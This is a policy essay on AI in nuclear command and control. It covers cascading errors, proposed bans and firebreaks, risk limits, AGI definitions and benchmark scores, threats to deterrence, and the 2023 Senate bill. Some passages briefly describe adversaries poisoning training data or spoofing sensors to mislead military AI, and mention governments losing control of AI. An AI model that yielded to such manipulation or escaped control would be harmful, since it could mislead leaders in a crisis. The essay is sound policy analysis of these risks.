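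Better average performance would not remove the concern about reliability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that several of the more than 60 specialists at a February 2026 meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning that a model can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. This makes it hard to certify a model as safe in general. Agents are even harder to certify. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several assumptions of ordinary testing that agents challenge, including that a system's behaviour is bounded and repeatable and that old test results stay valid.

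### Manipulated inputs and training data

An enemy could cause some of these failures on purpose, either by disguising what the sensors detect or by poisoning the training data. Kimball (2026) lists data poisoning among the dangers in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy in July. He adds that AI could give attackers more ways into nuclear command systems during a crisis. Shanahan also expects forged recordings of political and military leaders, and disinformation written by language models to distort the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war.

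Erin Dumbacher fears that a forged video could mislead a leader or an AI-supported intelligence platform, according to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian news report by Dnes.bg on her Foreign Affairs article. She wants people to keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent hallucination and spoofing.

The seriousness of the danger depends partly on the likely attacker's motives. A nuclear-armed rival has little reason to fake a nuclear attack, because its opponent might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack or to make the opponent distrust its own sensors. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight might try to create a false alarm, but it would probably find the classified sensors harder to reach than the public information that analysts also use.

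### Errors that spread between linked systems

Suppose an image program labels a lorry as a mobile missile launcher, with 70% confidence. A second program adds it to the count of launchers outside their bases, without recording the 70%. A language model then writes that the enemy's forces are dispersing, and a fourth program raises its estimate of their readiness. An adviser who reads the last two outputs sees two reports that seem to confirm each other, though both depend on the same uncertain label.

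Shanahan calls these cascading effects and expects them to become more dangerous as armed forces connect more models. The arithmetic partly supports him. If five programs in a chain are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right about 95% of the time. With twenty programs, the figure is about 82%. A later program or a person may catch an earlier error, but Shanahan doubts that people will do so reliably under stress, because of automation bias. He also warns of "emergent" behaviour, meaning results that nobody programmed and that arise when simpler parts interact, but he gives no example from a nuclear system.

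Agahi draws an example from the 2026 war against Iran, a conventional war in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. She cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, to warn against relying on AI-generated assessments when nobody has properly verified the underlying intelligence. Unverified intelligence would mislead human planners too, so the case supports checking intelligence more than it supports blaming the AI.

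Errors can also cross from conventional forces into nuclear ones when the two share software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. AI is central to turning the incoming data into a picture of events, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Kimball warns that a cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional operations might look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and that a wrong setting in software written mainly for conventional use might contribute to an accidental nuclear launch. Both could happen with ordinary shared software, but AI makes them worse, mainly because its errors are harder to trace.

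A rule that covered only nuclear command would miss some of these paths. Lin imagines an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders might take the attack as a sign that a nuclear strike was coming, even though neither side had any AI in its nuclear systems.

### What the critics would restrict

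Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, does not want to halt military AI. He thinks it will be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery. But he thinks there may be no better case than nuclear operations for applying the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave danger is a reason to hold back. He asks military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies now, and he would accept outright prohibitions where those studies show that the combined effects of AI are too harmful.

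Lin sets out five principles. People remain the most important part of nuclear command, and promises of human control should describe what those people do. States should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture, because a country that plans to launch its missiles on warning has more to fear from a false alarm than one that can wait. International limits on AI are unlikely, since inspectors could not verify what a computer was running. States can still reduce the risks from their own AI by choosing its uses carefully. AI can also sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to identify who may enter a weapons site.

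For the fourth principle, Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table shows how they apply to predictive maintenance, which he accepts as a safer way to gain experience, and to assessing a possible attack.

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Assessing a possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually: a crew replaces a good part | No: a mistake could lead to war |
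| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Only for parts of the task |
| People have time to review the output | Usually days or weeks | Minutes |
| People can compare the output with known facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Perhaps not before a leader must decide |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, with scheduled maintenance | Depends on the design |
| Something can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, through inspection and spares | Depends on other sensors and on willingness to wait |

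Lin says that policymakers cannot measure the conditions on one scale, but that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets. Simply counting them would be a mistake, since an attack-assessment program could meet four or five and still be unacceptable because of what one error might cause.

Kimball would write some limits into law and international agreements. He proposes "firebreaks", meaning barriers that stop an automated process from leading to the use of nuclear weapons unless a person approves. One would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. Another would bar AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or from choosing new ones during a war. The proposals draw on a joint project of the Arms Control Association, the European Leadership Network and a laboratory at Berkeley, which are preparing a list of possible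 measures. The network's *Firebreaks* describes the project.

Kimball is stricter than Lin about targets chosen in peacetime. Lin gives preplanned target selection as an example of a use that leaves people time to check. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also considers planning one of the safer uses in a paper printed with the Federation's 2026 report. He points out that US analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images, the basis of much military targeting, and thinks such tools may help prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But Long and Lin share Kimball's concern about targeting in real time. Long considers it risky to let AI redesign an attack under way, even with a president's authorisation.

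None of these writers would exclude AI from the whole nuclear enterprise. Lin calls autocompleting words in an official report an uncontroversial use, and Kimball's firebreak allows AI in early warning if it has no connection to launch authority. A complete ban would also be hard to carry out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, so a government would have to remove them or adopt a definition of AI that left them out. The misconception argument is strongest against such a ban. It is much weaker against Kimball's rule on targets or Shanahan's objection to language models in nuclear intelligence, because each concerns a specific task and gives a reason to distrust the software in it.

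### A numerical limit on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan reject both bans on particular kinds of AI and reliance on a human in the loop, because a state can follow either rule and still run a dangerous system. Operators may trust false information, or distrust a correct warning and hesitate. Saltini and Pan would instead limit the danger itself, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power stations. The commission explains its method with the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, though the designer may use a rip-cord or an automatic device. In 1986 it decided that the chance of a reactor accident causing a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year of operation.

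Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch in nuclear command below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Engineers would estimate this risk with an event tree, a diagram of the ways in which one failure can lead to others. Suppose an AI system produces convincing but false threat data once in ten years. Other sensors fail to correct it 1 time in 100, operators then fail to catch it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the false warning orders a launch 1 time in 100. These invented figures give a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, which uses up the whole allowance. If the operators come to rely on the AI and miss half the errors that reach them, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000 per year, even though a human is still in the loop.

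The method shows what a promise of human control leaves out, but nobody has reliable figures to put into it. No statistics exist on how often leaders launch after a false warning, and such methods are worst at estimating the human steps. Saltini and Pan admit that confident estimates may be impossible, and that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high. They think the attempt would still show that human control alone is not enough. But a government that published a doubtful estimate below the limit could create the same false sense of security that they want to dispel.

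### Fail-safe reviews

Another proposal is for each government to inspect its own nuclear system before relying on AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are periodic, independent examinations of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause nuclear use. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the safeguards involved, including coded locks on weapons and the rule that no single person can launch one. Congress ordered a US review in 2022, the first in more than 30 years, and the reviewers finished it in 2024.

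Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She would examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as launch decisions, because AI used in those areas may shape what leaders believe before they decide.

A state can carry out a review without negotiating, so reviews avoid the verification problem that makes Lin doubt international agreements. But a review only finds weaknesses, and a government can keep the results secret or leave the weaknesses unfixed. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) asks for more outside scrutiny, with independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI. His proposal would reassure other states more, but it depends on governments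 revealing some of what they now hide.

### The comparison with people and older software

Whether a warning centre would be safer without AI depends on what the AI would replace. Older programs also fail, and tired operators misread screens. Long makes this comparison for early warning, which is already highly automated. He accepts that AI could cause a false alarm but considers the risk "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system. Like Puwal, he thinks *WarGames* and *Terminator* are unhelpful guides, though he judges each use of AI separately.

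There is some reason to expect an improvement. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. She adds that AI could recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor, and that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a study for NTI, list improved confidence in warning among the opportunities from commercial technology. None of this evidence includes a measured false alarm rate for the new software or the old, so Long's "likely" remains an expert's judgement.

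Shanahan accepts that people will always be fallible and that AI will match or exceed them in more and more security tasks. He argues that AI is still not always the right answer, because machines cannot reproduce human common sense, understanding of context or moral judgement. It is hard to prove that machines can never do so. Lin's training-tape example supports a narrower and better argument, because it identifies a kind of error that a system confined to sensor data could not catch, however accurate it was on average. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, makes a related argument in the journal Survival. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report, he holds that officers have prevented disaster by departing from procedure when an alarm made no sense.

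A panellist at the Federation's 2026 meeting argued that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation helps to calm it by giving diplomats time to talk. By that standard, software that was as accurate as a human team but ten times faster could still make the whole system more dangerous. Kimball argues that AI would add its errors to those of leaders who may already behave irrationally. This is persuasive where the AI supplies extra advice, but less so where it replaces an older program that makes more mistakes.

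Saltini and Pan come closest to accepting the comparison, because their limit would apply to any command system, whether it ran on "floppy disks or frontier AI". They also state a second goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, which can conflict with the limit. If the present risk of accidental launch were 1 in 1,000,000 per year and AI halved it, the new system would meet the second goal, but its risk would still be five times their suggested limit. A government would then have equally good reasons to install the AI and to change the rest of the system, for instance by giving up plans to launch on warning.

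The Federation's participants wanted evaluators to test people and software together rather than the model alone. For early warning, that would mean giving the same simulated alarms to crews with and without the AI, including false signals that neither the crews nor the engineers had prepared for.

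## The argument that AI is no longer narrow

The misconception argument and the case for limits on unreliable software can both assume that the AI in nuclear forces is narrow. Other writers reject this assumption, arguing that a choice between narrow AI and AGI leaves out the best-known systems now in use, which handle many kinds of work but do not match people at every kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars of international relations have overwhelmingly written about narrow AI.

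The argument that AI is no longer narrow can mean either that general-purpose models already do not fit the division between narrow AI and AGI, or that AGI is near enough for governments to plan for it. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, since a person can accept that today's language models are broad and still expect AGI to take decades.

### Breadth, skill and independence

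Part of the confusion comes from treating AGI as a single property. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates autonomy (acting independently), generality (the range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Aguirre thinks many people use "AGI" to mean a system with high levels of all three, a combination he finds only in humans. A chess program is very competent but narrow, while a chatbot covers a huge range of subjects but only responds when prompted.

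Puwal opposes a ban on the grounds that today's AI lacks independent thought and self-awareness. Even if he is right about both, a system can be broad and dangerous without them. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that AI must be conscious to pose a threat, because developers train systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies whether or not the systems experience anything.

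### Definitions that testers can apply

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. It graded systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general, and treated autonomy separately. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as Virtuoso Narrow AI.

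Language models appear in two places on this scale. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI. It also lists the best language models at a higher level, Competent, but only as Narrow AI for tasks such as short essays and simple coding.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scale still treated generality as a choice between narrow and general. They proposed five grades of breadth instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of tests and any revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. Governments that borrowed the scale for a treaty would need to take over those decisions.

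*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of research on mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. A system needs 100% to count as AGI.

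| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

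These two OpenAI models were neither narrow in the old sense nor close to the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that current AI was narrower overall than well-educated people but far better at some tasks. They also warned that developers can hide a weakness with a workaround. A model that cannot store new memories may appear to remember a project because its users paste in the whole file each time. This creates what they call a "brittle illusion of general capability", and it stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

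The total depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably make differently. Leaving out memory storage and weighting the other nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% despite having no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the score for each ability.

Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing ten faculties and comparing each result with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It calls for independent checks on the results and private test questions, so that no model has seen the answers in training. The paper includes profiles only for hypothetical systems, because several faculties still lack good tests. The largest gaps in testing are in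 attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which includes a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. Metacognition would matter greatly in a warning centre, where an operator needs to know when a situation is beyond the software's abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tests whether a system can learn something new. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. In spring 2026, leading models could barely play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

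OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels.

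OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the top of the benchmark, citing the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the company declared the AGI era on the strength of this result, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize does say on OpenAI's launch page, though, that Astra had effectively reached human parity on this benchmark. OpenAI later revised five of the metrics it had published at the launch.

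Which score is more useful depends on the question. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral and the adapter as specific to OpenAI, so the 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% better shows what a customer could do with Astra and the right software. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems for this reason, but they acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness. They compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator.

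Even a perfect score on the ARC puzzles would be weak evidence of general intelligence under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. They place the puzzles under reasoning about new problems, which is worth ten points. GPT-5 already had seven of those, so full marks would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%. The difference between Astra's two scores also comes from how the harness handles earlier work, which suggests that memory is still a weakness that outside software can partly make up for.

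The table applies several definitions to Astra's published results. The verdicts are inferences from those results, not ratings by the people who wrote the definitions.

| Definition | Requirement | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI (Mishra and Reiner) | Performs specific tasks and cannot transfer knowledge between fields | No, since OpenAI reports strong results in mathematics, programming, cybersecurity and office work |
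| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Very probably |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Reaches the median skilled adult at most such tasks | Possibly, but nobody can tell from a few benchmarks |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Scores 100% across ten abilities | Not shown, and memory storage is the likeliest obstacle |
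| AGI (Rendall and colleagues) | Matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks | Not shown |

The version of the argument about the present therefore still holds despite the dispute over Astra, because Astra isn't narrow by Mishra and Reiner's definition, whatever one thinks of OpenAI's announcement. But these results don't show that any nuclear command centre uses Astra, and the public evidence reviewed earlier points mostly to older and narrower software.

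### When experts expect AGI

The best-known survey of researchers dates from 2023. Rendall and colleagues report that its 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast timelines have since shortened quickly, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

Company leaders have given much earlier dates. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away. These leaders know their own unreleased systems, but they also raise money on the promise of such AI.

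A few researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in the magazine Noema in October 2023, and Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar case in Nature in 2026. But Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that significant barriers made an AGI score of 100% unlikely within the next year.

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. Outperforming people at nearly all tasks is much harder than matching an educated adult on a set of mental tests, so two forecasters who expect the same technical progress could name dates many years apart.

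Nuclear planners may not need to decide who is right. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast interview, the former State Department nuclear specialist Chris McGuire points out that governments buy submarines to use for 30 to 50 years. A submarine that enters service in 2031 and lasts 40 years will operate until 2071, well past even the survey's date of 2047. Planning for AGI can therefore make sense for a navy even if the company leaders are wrong by two decades, but lawmakers regulating the software in use today have less reason to wait for AGI.

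### One model doing many jobs in a headquarters

A narrow tool can do only the task it was built for. If a military command buys software that predicts when missile parts will fail, nobody can use it to choose targets, so approving the tool in effect approves only one use.

A general-purpose model has no such limit. Suppose a headquarters approves one to summarise diplomatic cables. During a crisis, an officer asks the same model which of an enemy's bases matter most, and a colleague asks it to compare two retaliation plans. The software has not changed, but it is now giving advice on nuclear targeting. A list of permitted systems would still allow this use, so the rules would need to restrict tasks, and the command would also need to control who could use the model, what data it could read and which tools it could operate.

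Developers already offer models for this kind of mixed work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a language model from the US company Scale AI, as a system for command, targeting and writing reports. Based on public information up to 2024, the paper classifies Defense Llama and ChatBIT, a Chinese military model, as demonstrated rather than deployed. Neither is a nuclear system, but Pranay Vaddi, former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that a frontier model (one of the most capable available) might be integrated into NC3 to combine intelligence faster and perhaps more accurately than people can.

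Using one model for several jobs also weakens the protection that separate checks provide. If three independent programs each have a 1 in 100 chance of misreading a troop movement as preparation for an attack, all three will make that mistake together about once in a million cases. If a single model does all three jobs and tends to repeat its mistakes, the chance could be close to 1 in 100, and agreement among its three reports would add little to the evidence from one.

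Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that regulators should judge a system by its behaviour rather than by labels such as "general intelligence". They argue that definitions requiring full autonomy or superhuman learning leave out most of the weapons that armies already use. They would apply stricter oversight to a system that meets two conditions. First, machine learning must be necessary for the system to function and must bring risks such as misidentified targets. Second, the system must contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force. A narrow program that identifies tanks could meet both conditions, and so could a language model that advises a general, but a language model that only writes press releases would not.

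For nuclear weapons, they go further and want a binding ban on AI making launch decisions, even under human oversight. They would also either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or tightly limit it. The limit on advice would be the hardest part to write for a general-purpose model, because a summary can influence a president as much as an explicit recommendation, and a law would have to specify which summaries count as advice.

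McGuire, who worked for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, opposes any rule that goes much beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls "no AI in NC3" a profoundly wrong version of the commission's recommendation, because he expects AI to improve early warning greatly. He and Simmons-Edler's group agree that a machine should not make the first decision to launch. They disagree about AI's role in the information and advice that precede that decision, where a general-purpose model would mostly be used.

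The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that an AI model's breadth and its reliability can be at issue together. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not rejected fully autonomous weapons in principle during its negotiations with the department, but considered the technology not ready. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said in an article about the dispute that the department still required a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and was not considering a change. Neither account suggests that the parties were arguing about a machine launching missiles. Anthropic objected that today's AI was not reliable enough for one of the model's many possible uses. The supplier of such a model has to negotiate over uses that the maker of a single-purpose tool could exclude by design.

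### Upsetting deterrence from outside the command system

AI could also affect nuclear weapons without entering any country's command system. Deterrence depends on each side believing that it could retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways AI could undermine this belief. Better analysis of intelligence data could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines. Fast autonomous weapons, such as small drones, could damage command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves, perhaps without clearly justifying a nuclear response.

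General AI might do the intelligence analysis itself, or it might speed up research into better narrow tools. In the second case, the program that locates a submarine could be entirely narrow. Neither a rule that covered only AGI nor a ban on AI in nuclear command would apply to it.

Submarines matter most here because countries count on them to survive a first strike. Suppose a country keeps four at sea and an attacker has to find all of them at once. If the searches are independent and each succeeds half the time, the attacker finds all four about 6% of the time. If each succeeds 80% of the time, that rises to about 41%. But the searches may not be independent, because a method that detects one submarine will probably detect others of the same design, so a single advance could expose the whole force.

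The two former officials on ChinaTalk disagree about how soon this could happen. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and doubts navies can count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think transparent oceans are close, but he says a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. He can imagine countries agreeing to leave each other's submarines alone, but he doubts the United States would give up its lead in finding them, because its war plans include attacks on enemy nuclear forces.

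Rendall and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. One country might then build a missile defence that stopped every warhead, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such a defence and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

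This answer is persuasive because, as Singer argued, rivals have little to judge each other's AI by. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might therefore enter a war expecting to win. A government might also attack early to stop a rival from gaining a lasting advantage. They see reasons to doubt that it would, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the same dismissal could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

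Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the claim, made by advocates of racing to AGI, that the winner would gain enough power to dominate everyone else. They argue that a country may need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, and that rivals can copy or steal models. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture. These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would bring world domination, but a government would need much less power to threaten a few submarines.

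Rendall and colleagues admit that nobody can predict how superintelligence would affect deterrence, and they compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The claims about submarine detection deserve more weight, since navies can test sensors and countermeasures now. These dangers are reasons to slow the competition in AI and to make agreements that protect each side's ability to retaliate, but none of them supports banning AI from nuclear defences in particular.

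### Benchmark scores and judgement in war

Sceptics reply that doing well on tests does not show good judgement in a war. An ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, even if the player has to discover them. In a nuclear crisis, leaders may not know what their opponent wants, and the opponent may change its aims in response to what they do. Burnell and colleagues accept that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

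Vaddi argues that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision, which draws on a president's experience and sense of how people at home and abroad will react. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, supports him with an example from the war against Iran. A computer might predict with 97% certainty that a bomb would kill the country's leader, but it could not predict with much confidence who would replace him or whether unrest would follow. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy whom Rendall and colleagues cite, wrote in 2018 that a program built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Language models, however, learn from human writing rather than from a theory of rational choice, so his example is a weaker objection to them than the broader complaint that nobody has shown how they would judge a real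 opponent.

The reply is a strong argument against letting a model decide on war, but hardly anyone in this debate proposes that. It applies less to the work below that level. When Schneider suggested that AI agents would eventually gather and combine intelligence better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old", Vaddi agreed that this was probably true. If so, armed forces will have good reasons to use broad models for that work.

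Human judgement has never faced the full test either, because no leader has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. But leaders do have a record of crises that ended without nuclear war, which a newly released model lacks. A model could also score 99.9% on a benchmark of ability and still be reckless. Burnell and colleagues would also test a system's tendencies, including how readily it takes risks, separately from its abilities.

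## What the proposed bans and pledges say

The main proposals restrict particular functions, most often the decision to launch, rather than AI of every kind. Their stated reasons concern human responsibility, the laws of war and the time leaders have to decide, not the danger of machines with goals of their own. This suggests that supporters of a ban don't have the AI of films in mind. One American bill from 2026 comes closer to a ban on AI as such, because it would forbid the use of any AI in choosing nuclear targets.

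### The 2023 bill

Puwal quoted from only one proposal, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023). Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced it with Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Its backers in the House of Representatives included a Republican, Ken Buck.

The section with legal force does not refer to AI, although the title does. It would stop the government from spending money to use an "autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets "for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon".

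The bill borrows the term "autonomous weapons system" from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The ban therefore depends on who controls the weapon, regardless of its software. Puwal thought any such law would need a careful definition of AI, which he rightly considered difficult, but this bill does not need one. It also leaves the armed forces free to use AI in maintenance, early warning and communications.

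The sponsors listed nine findings to justify the bill, most of which cite American policy or the law of war. The sources cited include the Pentagon's law of war manual, a treaty that prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop. Another is a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the United States affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. No finding mentions AGI, self-awareness or machines with aims of their own. Much of the bill would have turned an existing promise into a spending rule that a later president could not have dropped without Congress.

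In the findings, the sponsors cited a State Department declaration of February 2023, which said that states should maintain human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. Kimball notes that the current version no longer contains this promise.

The passage closest to film language is one that the sponsors took from Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which argued that robots lack "compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment". Markey also referred to robots when he announced the bill, saying that humans should hold the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots". Human Rights Watch objected to what machines lack, whereas people fear Skynet because of its goals. That objection applies at least as well to a narrow program as to AGI.

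The bill does mention AI by name in a nonbinding section that records the opinion of Congress, where the sponsors wrote that AI should not make "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". That sentence covers only the decision to launch, not the rest of nuclear command.

AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, dates this bill to 1 May 2023 and lists it as defunct. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was a general order on AI. It dealt with the danger that AI could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but it set no rule for AI in nuclear command and left military uses to a later memorandum. Puwal wrote that 2023 ended with Congress introducing the bill and Biden signing an executive order "on the subject", which is wrong on both points. The framework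 that accompanied the memorandum in October 2024, six months after Puwal's article appeared, did forbid agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from presidential decisions on nuclear use.

### Two missiles under the bill's definitions

Puwal's most specific objection was that the bill might be so broad that it would accidentally ban missiles with several warheads, which the United States has had since the early 1970s. After launch, such a missile changes course and releases each warhead on its own path, without help from an operator.

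If planners give a missile three targets (an airfield, a port and a radar station) and the president orders the launch, the funding ban does not apply. An autonomous weapons system must be able both to select and to engage targets after someone activates it, and this missile does not select its targets, because the planners chose them all. The phrase "select or engage" in the ban gives Puwal's worry some support, since the missile does engage targets, but the phrase describes what an autonomous weapons system may not do, and the missile does not meet the definition of such a system.

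Even if a court did classify the missile as autonomous, the ban would probably not apply, because it makes an exception for meaningful human control, and people controlled the choice of targets, the time of launch and the manner of attack. Puwal quotes both the ban and the definition of an autonomous weapons system but leaves out this exception. The sponsors can hardly have meant to require human control after launch, because nobody can steer a ballistic missile in flight, and even a missile with a single warhead would then fail the test.

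The bill treats Puwal's own example of a future AI weapon, from NATO Review, very differently. The example is a missile heading for a naval base. If its pattern-recognition software determined that the submarines there had already put to sea, the missile would abandon the planned explosion in the atmosphere and strike underwater elsewhere. It would meet the definition of an autonomous weapons system because software would have selected a target after launch. The exception would not apply because no person would have chosen the new location or manner of attack.

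The planners could change this result by listing both the base and one small stretch of water as targets, and programming the missile to switch to the water if the base is empty. The software would then only choose between targets that people had selected. If the missile could search the open sea for submarines, nobody would know before launch where the warhead would explode.

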